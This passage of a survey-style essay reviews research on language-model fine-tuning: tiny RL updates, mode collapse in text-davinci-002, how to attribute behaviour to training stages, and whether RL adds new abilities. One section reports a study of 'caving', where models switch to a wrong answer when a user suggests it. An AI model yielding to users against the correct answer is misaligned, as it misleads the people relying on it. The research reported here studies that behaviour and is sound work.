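The matrices U, Σ and V hold the strongest patterns in W, called its principal directions, and usually just two of them. P₁ to Pᵤ are small random matrices that stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many weight matrices can share. The resulting change is confined to the principal directions and has very low rank, but it is spread across the whole matrix. Mukherjee and colleagues saw sparse, high-rank changes in ordinary RL. So although ordinary RL tends to avoid the principal directions (the off-principal bias), RL can still succeed when a method confines it to them.

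GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training 13 parameters (26 bytes in bf16), and to 95% by training 120. SFT reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

Morris and colleagues also trained the model on harder competition problems and tested it more widely. These are the scores in per cent:

| Test | Untrained | 13 numbers | 196 numbers | All 7.6 billion |
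|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |

On average, updating 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the gain from full training, and updating 196 gave 87%. But the untrained model's GSM8K score is 88.2% here and 76% in the first experiment. The first and last columns come from another research group, so the prompts or the marking may have differed. The gain on GSM8K shrinks from 15 points to less than 4 when measured from the higher baseline. The harder tests are better evidence that a tiny update can produce a large gain, though their baselines come from the same outside group.

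The update's thirteen bf16 numbers hold 208 bits, so training can choose among at most 2²⁰⁸ versions of the model, all built from the same frozen weights. That is too little to store a collection of mathematical facts or worked methods, so nearly everything the model uses to solve a problem must come from its earlier training. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance towards longer answers.

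The argument implies a limit on how much new information the update can carry, but it doesn't rule out new behaviour. One line of code can call existing functions in a combination nobody has tried, and the resulting program may do something new. A small update could likewise join abilities the model had never used together. Finding out whether this happens requires testing what the model could do before training.

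The existence of a 13-number solution also does not show that ordinary RL finds the same one. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was already specialised in mathematics, training 196 numbers raised the average from 37.2 to 43.7, while full training reached 59.5. Over 70% of the gain from full training therefore needed a larger update, and the argument from size is much weaker for that part. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and smaller models generally needed more numbers than larger ones. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining, which would make its skills unusually easy to bring out.

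A small update can also take a lot of training to find. The GSM8K runs went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts each, which makes about 90,000 sampled answers. To separate the size of an update from the amount of training needed to find it, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) first trains a larger LoRA add-on with RL, then uses that model as a teacher for a student with a TinyLoRA add-on. The student kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In the mathematics runs, this method produced about 10% more reward than training TinyLoRA directly with RL, which suggests that a tiny add-on can hold more than direct RL training puts into it.

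The contrast with SFT may arise because an automatic check in RL supplies at most one bit per attempt, right or wrong, whereas SFT pushes the model to reproduce every token of a written solution, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right. An add-on with 13 numbers has no capacity to spare for that wording. But the comparison changes both the method and the source of the text, since SFT used written solutions from a dataset and RL used the model's own attempts. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's own outputs might give a different result.

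### Mechanisms before and after fine-tuning

The view that fine-tuning mainly redirects existing abilities is older than TinyLoRA. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this the "Surface Alignment Hypothesis". Its supporters pointed out that about 1,000 examples could be enough to turn a base model into a usable assistant, and that SFT mostly shifted the probabilities of stylistic tokens. In 2024 several groups, including Jain and colleagues, studied models' internals and reported that fine-tuning often strengthened, wrapped or bypassed existing mechanisms. A "wrapper" is a small learned change that affects when a model uses an ability but leaves the ability intact.

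Results from newer comparisons vary more, partly because they measure different things. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that a model's internal activations pointed in almost the same direction before and after SFT. But when Chopra used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into many separate features, the active features differed significantly. The autoencoder had learned its features from the base model, so some of this difference may arise because it fits the fine-tuned model less well.

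*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting a similar tool to both models at once. It compares a base model with an SFT version and, separately, with an RL version. In each pair, most features were about equally strong in both models, and few were specific to one. SFT and RL differed in how these few features were distributed.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed one mechanism through successive training stages. They studied "caving", in which a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly but switches to a wrong option when the user adds something like "I think the answer is B". People often blame caving on alignment training. The researchers looked for the attention heads (parts of a network that carry information between tokens) responsible for it. In three models, resetting eight heads to the state they had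 without the user's hint undid 69 to 92% of the switches, while resetting eight random heads undid at most 8%.

These heads already existed in the base models. When Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's weights for the heads into a finished assistant, the assistant caved about as often as before. Most base models also caved when given the question as plain text. They seemed resistant only in chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns, because they rarely answered correctly in that format. In plain text, post-training reduced caving in four of six model families.

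After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, a Llama base model caved in chat format at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Two hundred programming examples had nearly the same effect. Without any training, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the rate of caving from 22% to 69% on a set of questions where an assistant model caves. This fits the older wrapper idea well, since SFT made an existing mechanism work in a new format without examples of the habit in the training data.

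The final RL stage further increased the influence of the hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. For two models, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after RL. With hints such as "I think the answer is B", the swap moved each version 61 to 73% of the way to the other's behaviour. RL had evidently changed how strongly the models used the mechanism, and much of the change acted through layers below the heads that attend to the suggested option.

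The weight copying covered only some of the weights in these heads, so post-training may have changed the heads in other ways. The same heads also contributed only modestly to free-form answers. The post-training recipe mattered too. Meta's assistant and Tülu 3 started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama base, but a hint raised the probability of the wrong option by 15 to 16 percentage points less in Meta's assistant than in Tülu 3.

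## What does it mean to credit a behaviour to a training method?

People sometimes credit a behaviour to a method that the developer never used. In 2022, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 became known for giving much the same answer each time it was asked the same question, which researchers call mode collapse. Many users put this down to RLHF (reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences). Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an essay by a researcher who writes as Janus, originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. When Janus asked "Are bugs real?", the model nearly always replied that there was no one answer, often giving the next token a probability above 99%. When Janus asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the model favoured 97. The older model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

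The sampling settings did not cause the habit. Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the answers, and raising it to 1.9 made them incoherent. The habit was evidently in the model's parameters, so some stage of training had probably produced it.

OpenAI had encouraged the RLHF explanation. Its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presented the InstructGPT models as products of RLHF and announced that they were now the default on its API, the service through which developers use its models. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the deployed versions used a "similar but slightly different training method". It later described that method as SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Before the correction, Janus had spent months discussing the model's odd behaviour with dozens of people, and none had questioned the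 premise that it was trained with RLHF.

### Habits that pass through the data

The correction doesn't rule out RLHF as an indirect cause. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the rated samples came from a mix of earlier trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had picked up the habit during RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned it from their samples. Training one model on the outputs of another, called distillation, can pass on habits nobody meant to copy. But OpenAI didn't say how it had trained the earlier models, so this is only a possibility.

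The ratings could also have narrowed the data. Suppose an earlier model gives evasive answers 60% of the time, and labellers give top marks to half of the evasive answers but only a tenth of the direct ones. Then 30% of all answers are evasive and top-rated, and 4% are direct and top-rated. If only top-rated answers are used for fine-tuning, 88% of the examples are evasive. A model trained to imitate them will be more evasive than the earlier model, even without reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

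Still, this procedure comes close to RL. *DeepSeekMath* compares methods using a formula in which imitating only the top-rated samples gives those samples a weight of 1 and all others 0. This would be a simple form of RL, with the rating as the reward, if the samples came from the model being trained, but for text-davinci-002 they came mostly from other models. People who knew every detail of the training might still disagree about whether to call it RL.

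According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI did use RLHF to train its next model, text-davinci-003, with an algorithm called PPO. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* tested both models and found that text-davinci-003 didn't share the preference for 97. Across four prompts that asked for random numbers, the base model's choices weren't consistently more spread out than those of the two later models. In another of Janus's examples, a story kept ending with the narrator walking out. The older davinci also ended it that way in six of ten attempts, so this habit wasn't specific to text-davinci-002.

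The test also gives weak evidence against inheritance. If RLHF models produce samples without the collapse, copying those samples can't explain it. But text-davinci-003 came out after text-davinci-002, so it can't have supplied the older model's training data, and earlier RLHF models may have behaved differently.

Not everyone accepts the measurement either. The test used entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. One commenter found text-davinci-003's poetry much narrower than text-davinci-002's, and pointed out that a model's wording can vary while its output still ends up in the same place every time. Token-level entropy could miss this, as in an extreme case from OpenAI that Paul Christiano had described, where a model trained too hard to produce positive text ended every story with a wedding party.

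*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured variety in wording and in meaning in the Olmo 3 models, and the results support the commenter's point. For story prompts, an index of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the fully trained reasoning model, while the average difference in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

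### How SFT and RL can each narrow a model's output

The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as it occurs in the training data. The model's answers should therefore be about as varied as the data. Consistent with this, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT raised or lowered diversity towards that of the target text, depending on the model and dataset. But *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) suggests that SFT may also make a model overconfident by fitting it too closely to a limited set of examples.

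The RL objective does not specify how often a model should give each answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward is enough to cause collapse. Suppose a reward model gives one good answer 1.0 and another 0.9. Without a KL penalty, the model maximises its average reward by always giving the first.

With a KL penalty, the best split between the two answers depends on the penalty's weight β. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the best odds are e^(0.1/β) to 1 in favour of the first. The model should then give the first answer 88% of the time at β = 0.05, and 55% of the time at β = 0.5. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* suggests that the KL penalty kept text-davinci-003 close to the variety of its base model. That could be right only if the penalty was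 large compared with the differences in reward.

So it was reasonable to suspect RLHF of causing mode collapse, even though OpenAI hadn't used it for this model. A method is a candidate cause of a habit if there is a mechanism by which it could produce that habit, but crediting the method requires a comparison.

### With the method and without it

The usual definition of credit is counterfactual:

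effect of a method = behaviour with the method − behaviour without it, all else equal

The behaviour can be anything measurable, such as a test score, a refusal rate or how often a model picks 97. Testing the finished model shows only how it behaves with the training method, so its behaviour without the method has to be measured in another training run or estimated.

For all else to be equal, the models compared must first share a starting model. Janus compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, but text-davinci-002 was probably trained from code-davinci-002, a newer model with further pretraining. Any difference from davinci could therefore come from that extra pretraining. Commenters on the later test raised the same problem, and the test then used code-davinci-002 for its comparison instead.

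The training data can differ too. OpenAI warned in its index of models that models trained with the same method might have used different data, so text-davinci-003 may differ from text-davinci-002 in more than its use of RLHF. A fair comparison also needs similar amounts of computation and similar care in tuning. If researchers try twenty learning rates for their own method and one for its rival, part of the measured advantage comes from the extra tuning. Both models also need the same evaluation, including the prompt format, the sampling settings and the measure itself. The choice of measure matters because two measures of variety can move in opposite directions, as they did for the Olmo 3 stories.

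Researchers can't always hold all of this equal. During RL, the model generates its own training text, so giving SFT and RL the same problems still leaves them with different text. Training both on the same fixed text removes this difference, but it also removes part of what RL does. The first approach compares two whole procedures, while the second is closer to comparing two ways of weighting the same examples. Both comparisons are legitimate, and they can give different answers.

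A claim about credit must also specify what would replace the method. Suppose a model scores 50 after SFT and 80 after a further stage of RL. Compared with stopping after SFT, RL added 30 points. If the developer could have used the same computation for more SFT and reached 65, RL's advantage over that alternative was only 15 points. Comparing text-davinci-002 with a model that had no fine-tuning addresses whether SFT on rated samples caused the preference for 97. Whether RLHF with the same ratings would also have caused it is a separate question that the published models don't resolve.

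Chance also affects training. Runs with different random seeds process the data in a different order and end with different parameters, so a difference between two single runs may be partly luck. Training each version with several seeds gives an average effect and some idea of how much it varies.

### Why credit may not divide

Even with every run available, it may be impossible to divide the credit between two methods. In this invented example, a developer has trained all four versions of a model and tested them in the same way:

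| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without SFT | 20 | 25 |
| With SFT | 50 | 80 |

SFT adds 30 points to the base model without RL (from 20 to 50) and 55 points with it (from 25 to 80). RL adds 5 points without SFT and 30 with it. All four figures are correct effects. Together the two stages add 60 points, 25 more than the sum of what each adds alone. Those 25 points are the interaction, which occurs only when the model has had both stages.

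GRPO shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves a certain problem in 1% of attempts and SFT raises this to 25%. A group of 8 attempts then contains at least one success 90% of the time, up from 8%. Since a group without a success provides no reward signal, RL can learn much more from this problem after SFT. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* argues that SFT can also worsen the results of later RL by making the model too narrow. Researchers can measure such interactions by varying the SFT and RL data together.

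One way to divide the total is to average each method's contribution over the two orders in which the methods can be counted. SFT gets 30 if it is counted first and 55 if it is counted second, for an average of 42.5. RL gets 5 if it is counted first and 30 if it is counted second, for an average of 17.5. The two averages add up to 60. Game theorists call this division the Shapley value. With two methods, it gives each one its separate effect plus half of the interaction.

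The order here refers only to the order in which we credit the methods. Both calculations use the same model, which had SFT before RL and scored 80. Running RL before SFT would be a different training run and might give a different score.

The average divides a total between the methods, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing a stage. Removing RL would lower the score by 30 points, not 17.5, and removing SFT would lower it by 55, not 42.5. A developer deciding whether to pay for the RL stage needs the 30-point figure, while someone who wants to know whether RL works on an untouched base model needs the 5-point figure. The shares also change if the calculation treats mid-training as a third method instead of part of the starting model.

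Averaging is more useful when two causes overlap. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments on caving, for instance, assistant examples and programming examples had nearly the same effect. If a developer trained on both sets and either one was enough to produce the habit, removing one would change almost nothing. Judged by that removal, neither set would get any credit, even though removing both would eliminate the habit. Averaging would give each set half the credit.

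### The same stages on different data

Karouzos and colleagues provide a real example of stages whose effects depend on what came before. They compared 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models from three lines of training. The Think models, which reason before they answer, and the Instruct models, which answer directly, both went through SFT, DPO and then RL. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RL. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and measured how much they differed in meaning, leaving out any written reasoning. The table gives the average over 15 tasks as a share of the base model's diversity:

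| | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

DPO removed 4 points of the original diversity in one line and 23 in the other. RL added 4 points in the Think line but removed 5 in the Instruct line and an average of 7 when it followed the base model directly. A single figure for either method's effect on diversity would hide these differences.

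Karouzos and colleagues think DPO reduced diversity less in the Think models because SFT had left them little to lose. This fits the figures, but the two DPO stages also used different preference pairs, which could also explain the difference. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train each SFT model on each DPO dataset.

The Instruct line also shows that the measured effect of a training stage depends on the starting point. Its SFT stage began from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model. That Think model had kept only 38% of the original diversity, and Instruct's SFT raised the share to 62%. The stage therefore added 24 percentage points, though a comparison with the base model would make it seem to have removed 38.

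The large drop during the Think models' SFT may be another case of inheritance. The reasoning examples came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct data came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that answers from only two teachers were too similar. DeepSeek-R1 had been trained with large-scale RL, so RL in the teacher may have contributed to a behaviour the student acquired during SFT. A direct test would keep the student and prompts the same and change only which model wrote the answers. Karouzos and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

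To test whether the reasoning format was narrowing the answers at runtime, they inserted an empty reasoning block, which made the Think models answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on HumanEval, a coding test, but diversity hardly recovered, with stories a small exception. So in most tasks the narrowing was in the trained parameters.

RL-Zero's 93% is harder to interpret because these models were also less accurate. They solved 50 to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for the final Think model. Some of their diversity came from wrong answers, which developers don't want. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 83% of the diversity loss remained on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval. How much harmful narrowing a training method causes therefore depends on the task.

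The small rise during the Think models' RL also seems to conflict with theory. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* proves, for a simplified choice problem, that GRPO without a KL penalty inevitably makes the output less diverse, and the Think models' RL used a variant of GRPO without that penalty. But a real training run may stop long before the predicted collapse, and what the model learns from one prompt can change its answers to others. The proof makes it sensible to expect narrowing by default, but it can't replace measuring the effect in a particular run.

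### Estimating a stage's effect without retraining

Repeating a run without one of its stages is the clearest way to tell what that stage contributes, but it takes a lot of compute. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* uses a simpler method and measures diversity after each step of a pipeline. This shows what each stage changed at the time, but later stages may undo or amplify the change.

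Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate how a stage affects the final model from records of a single training run. They define the effect of a stage S on an input x as

τ = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ₋ₛ)

Here θ stands for the final parameters, and θ₋ₛ for the parameters the run would have reached if it had skipped only the updates in stage S. The function γ measures performance, for example as the log-probability of the right answer. A positive τ means the stage helped.

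The method estimates θ₋ₛ one update at a time. It takes from the records how far an update moved the parameters, then calculates how the later updates would have shrunk or enlarged that shift. For a single parameter and plain gradient descent, each later step multiplies the shift by 1 − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature of the loss.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each step multiplies the shift by 0.8, so a shift of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.011 after ten steps. With a curvature of −2, the factor is 1.2 and the shift grows to about 0.62. Multiplying the final shift by the slope of γ gives the effect on performance. The full method does this for all parameters together and adds up the results for every update in the stage to get the stage's attribution score.

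This first-order approximation treats the effect of each shift as a straight line. It works best when the run without the stage would have stayed close to the actual run. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error. This limit quadruples if the stage's updates are twice as large, and it grows exponentially with the number of steps after the stage began. A short stage near the end of stable training is therefore the easiest to assess, and early pretraining is among the hardest.

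The approximation also leaves out interactions like the one in the earlier example. It adds up the scores of individual updates, so the score for two stages together is always the sum of their separate scores. In the example, removing SFT lowers performance by 55 points and removing RL lowers it by 30, but removing both lowers it by 60. A method that got the first two drops right would predict a drop of 85 points from removing both.

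### How well the estimates match retraining

Zhang and colleagues checked their scores by retraining models without the stage in question. In tests on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, the stages included a few batches with wrong labels and periods of training on rotated images. The correlation between estimated and actual effects across test images averaged 0.946. A method adapted from one that traces behaviour to individual training examples did almost as well, at 0.942.

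They then trained three larger models in three stages each. The first learned to recognise blonde hair in celebrity photographs (CelebA), the second to detect toxic online comments (CivilComments) and the third to find enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Only the second was a language model, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with an added output layer for classification. The correlations with retraining were:

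| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

These results are encouraging, especially for the comments, but a correlation only measures whether the estimates rise and fall with the actual effects. It would be perfect even if every estimate were double the actual effect. A high correlation therefore supports using the scores to find the examples that a stage affected most, but gives less support to a claim that the stage caused, say, 40% of a habit.

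Another experiment used the scores to choose which parts of training to skip. Hair colour was linked to gender in the CelebA photographs, so a model could learn to rely on gender instead of hair colour. Zhang and colleagues divided one training run into ten parts and scored each for how much it helped the model predict gender. Retraining without the two highest-scoring parts lowered the log-probability of the correct gender by 0.113, and retraining without the lowest-scoring part raised it by 0.086. Both changes went in the predicted direction, though the first lowered the probability by only about 11%.

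The scores are less useful when the cause isn't confined to particular batches. In one test, the researchers planted examples that taught an image classifier to respond to a hidden trigger. The scores clearly picked out batches of only planted examples, but when every batch mixed planted and ordinary images, they no longer separated harmful batches from harmless ones.

Applying the method to a large language model would take more work. The formulas assume stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, but developers usually train language models with Adam. The calculation also needs gradients and optimizer states from throughout the run, which outsiders seldom have. When these were recorded, training took about 1.1 to 1.2 times as long for small LoRA runs and three to six times as long for the image networks. The largest model in these speed tests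 had 410 million parameters, of which LoRA trained 788,000. Zhang and colleagues describe using their method on large models as an open question.

RL raises a more basic difficulty because it trains on text the model generates. The counterfactual run trains every stage after the skipped one on the same batches as before, which is reasonable for SFT, but a later RL stage would have produced different text. If SFT raised the success rate on a problem from 1% to 25%, skipping SFT would remove most of the successful attempts that RL learned from. A calculation based on the recorded attempts would keep those successes, so it would overestimate how well the model would do without SFT and give SFT too little credit. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to rerun RL from the model without SFT and let it generate new attempts.

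## Does reinforcement learning give a model abilities it did not have?

Reinforcement learning (RL) has made language models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally or also gives it new abilities. A common test is to give a model many attempts at each problem before and after RL, and see whether the trained version still solves more of them.

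### Many attempts before and after RL

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on models whose RL reward came from an automatic check (RLVR). For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO. The six test sets ranged from GSM8K's school problems to AIME 2024, a hard competition for American high-school students. They also compared models on programming and questions about images.

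The RL models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. These are the scores in per cent on problems left out of training:

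| | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose little and pass@256 on Omni-MATH fell by 4.4 points. By then the model had gone through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times, and its pass@1 on them had reached 42.5%, far above the 28.3% on new problems. The late drop in pass@256 may therefore come partly from overfitting a small training set.

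The results on individual problems are similar. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what RL can bring out. Other kinds of training can take a small model past that limit. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning clearly outperformed its base model at every number of attempts tested.

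### Why a solution must be sampled first

RL can reinforce a solution only after the model has produced it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often GRPO can learn anything from a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability

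q = 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

For a group of 8, this is 99% when p is 50%, 7.7% when p is 1%, and 0.08% when p is 0.01%. The hardest problems therefore contribute almost nothing, although those are where a new ability would show.

Yue and colleagues also argue that pretraining makes RL possible for language models but limits what it explores. Programs such as AlphaGo Zero started from random play and kept improving, but Go offers at most a few hundred moves at each turn. The number of possible texts is vastly larger, so a language model needs pretraining to produce anything that could earn a reward. Attempts very different from what the pretrained model tends to write are usually nonsense, and RL makes them less likely.

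This reasoning is sound for a single problem, but a model uses the same parameters for every problem. Success on easier problems can change how it attempts harder ones, including some on which it has never earned a reward. Failing a problem in a test also doesn't prove that the model can't solve it during training. Cai and colleagues calculate that a problem with no success in 256 attempts may still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, about one in eleven groups of 8 attempts would contain a correct one. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether RL stays within the base model's limits.

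### Problems with pass@k as a test of ability

A model given many attempts can reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. To control for this, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the model sometimes got right without any reasoning. On the remaining 18 problems, the curves for the base and RL models looked much as before.

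The researchers also read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On the filtered AIME set, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL model for 4 of 6. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the base models' success, at least on these few problems.

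Judging solutions by eye is hard, though. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues present as correct reaches the right answer, 73, because two arithmetic errors cancel out. The model gives the sum of four numbers as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. Its equation is right, so the method was sound, but a strict check of each step would have rejected the solution.

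Some tests also leave too little room for improvement. Qwen2.5-7B solves 96% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so RL could raise that score by at most 4 points. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that a benchmark of mixed difficulty can hide a new skill because easy problems dominate the average. They call this the "reranking illusion". Their objection is fair for MATH500 but weaker for Omni-MATH, where the base model left 31% of problems unsolved and RL still didn't help.

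A lower pass@256 doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost an ability. RL usually makes a model's attempts more alike, so 256 attempts try fewer different solutions. Yue and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the RL model's temperature until its output was as varied, token by token, as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced variety explained only part of the gap.

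A higher pass@k also doesn't always mean that the model has learned a new way of reasoning. Suppose a problem takes thirty steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete all thirty about twice in ten million attempts, so it will almost certainly fail a test that allows 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the problem on the first attempt 21% of the time. It would only have become more reliable at steps it could already do, even though the test would show it solving a problem it had failed before.

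Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. It plainly does for someone who needs the problem solved. To find out what has changed within the solutions, researchers need tasks where they know what the model learned before reinforcement learning and can check every step.

### Just beyond the pretraining range

The stricter version of pass@128 introduced earlier, which also checks the reasoning steps, comes from *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. In it, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch, so they knew everything the models had seen. The training text was 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems, about animals in a zoo for example, that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges and tested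 the models on problems with up to 20 operations.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems the model was trained on. This matches what Yue and colleagues found on standard benchmarks. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on problems beyond the pretraining range by up to 42%. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. Training directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations worked less well, as would be expected if most groups of attempts contained no success.

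Zhang and colleagues argue that the two sides disagreed because they tested tasks of different difficulty. Researchers who tested RL on mathematics that was well covered in pretraining found that it sharpened existing abilities, while those who tested it on unfamiliar synthetic tasks found new ones. This explanation fits Zhang and colleagues' own data well. It is less certain that it accounts for Yue and colleagues' results, because nobody outside Alibaba, Qwen's developer, knows what was in Qwen's pretraining data.

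Another experiment tested whether RL could extend longer reasoning from one setting to another. The models learned problems of every length in one setting, such as a zoo, but saw only the simplest two-operation problems in another, such as a school. RL then used equal numbers of problems from both. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to extend the longer reasoning to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and raised pass@128 by up to 60%. Many of the correct solutions to these longer problems had a different structure from those the model knew from the first setting, so it wasn't just reusing those solutions with the words changed.

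The 1% figure probably doesn't transfer to large models as a percentage. In this experiment, 1% of the training text is 100 million tokens, whereas 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data would be 55 billion. If a model needs a certain number of examples rather than a certain share, a tiny fraction of a modern training set could be enough. Zhang and colleagues varied the share but not the total, so we can't tell from their results which one matters.

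### Mid-training as a hidden cause

The same small models show how easily RL can get credit for the effects of an earlier stage. Zhang and colleagues added a mid-training stage between pretraining and RL, using problems with 11 to 14 operations, the same range as in the RL stage. To compare the stages fairly, they converted RL compute into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens, counting one RL problem with six attempts of 2,048 tokens each as about 20,000 tokens. They then divided a fixed amount of compute between the two stages in different proportions.

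On problems with 11 to 14 operations, the best pass@1 came from spending 80% of the budget on mid-training and 20% on RL. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, spending most of the budget on RL worked better, but combining it with some mid-training beat RL alone by 10.8%.

Someone who saw only the last stage of such a run would credit RL with the whole improvement. This matters when comparing model families. Qwen models respond far better to RL than Llama models do, and some improve even when the rewards are random. Zhang and colleagues cite other researchers' work in which Llama models caught up with Qwen under RL after mid-training on structured reasoning. If that result holds, part of what looks like RL's effect on Qwen depends on data that the developer added before RL began. An outsider who starts from a published "base" model cannot remove that contribution.

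### Choosing between known strategies

Krishnamurthy and colleagues controlled what a model knew before RL by inventing an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. Their puzzles use eleven numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, with scrambled labels. An "evaluation" problem gives a starting number and a list of steps, and asks for the result. For example, starting from 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 3. An "inversion" problem gives the steps and the result, and asks for the starting number.

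A model can work forwards through the steps, which suits evaluation problems, or backwards from the end, which suits inversion problems. Either strategy can handle the other type of problem by building up an equation, but this is clumsy and prone to error.

The researchers fine-tuned three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems with 2 to 5 steps. One version saw only forward solutions, another only backward solutions, and the last an even mix. RL followed, either on problems of the same length or on longer ones. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on problems with 6 to 9 steps:

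| Solutions in the SFT data | After SFT | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

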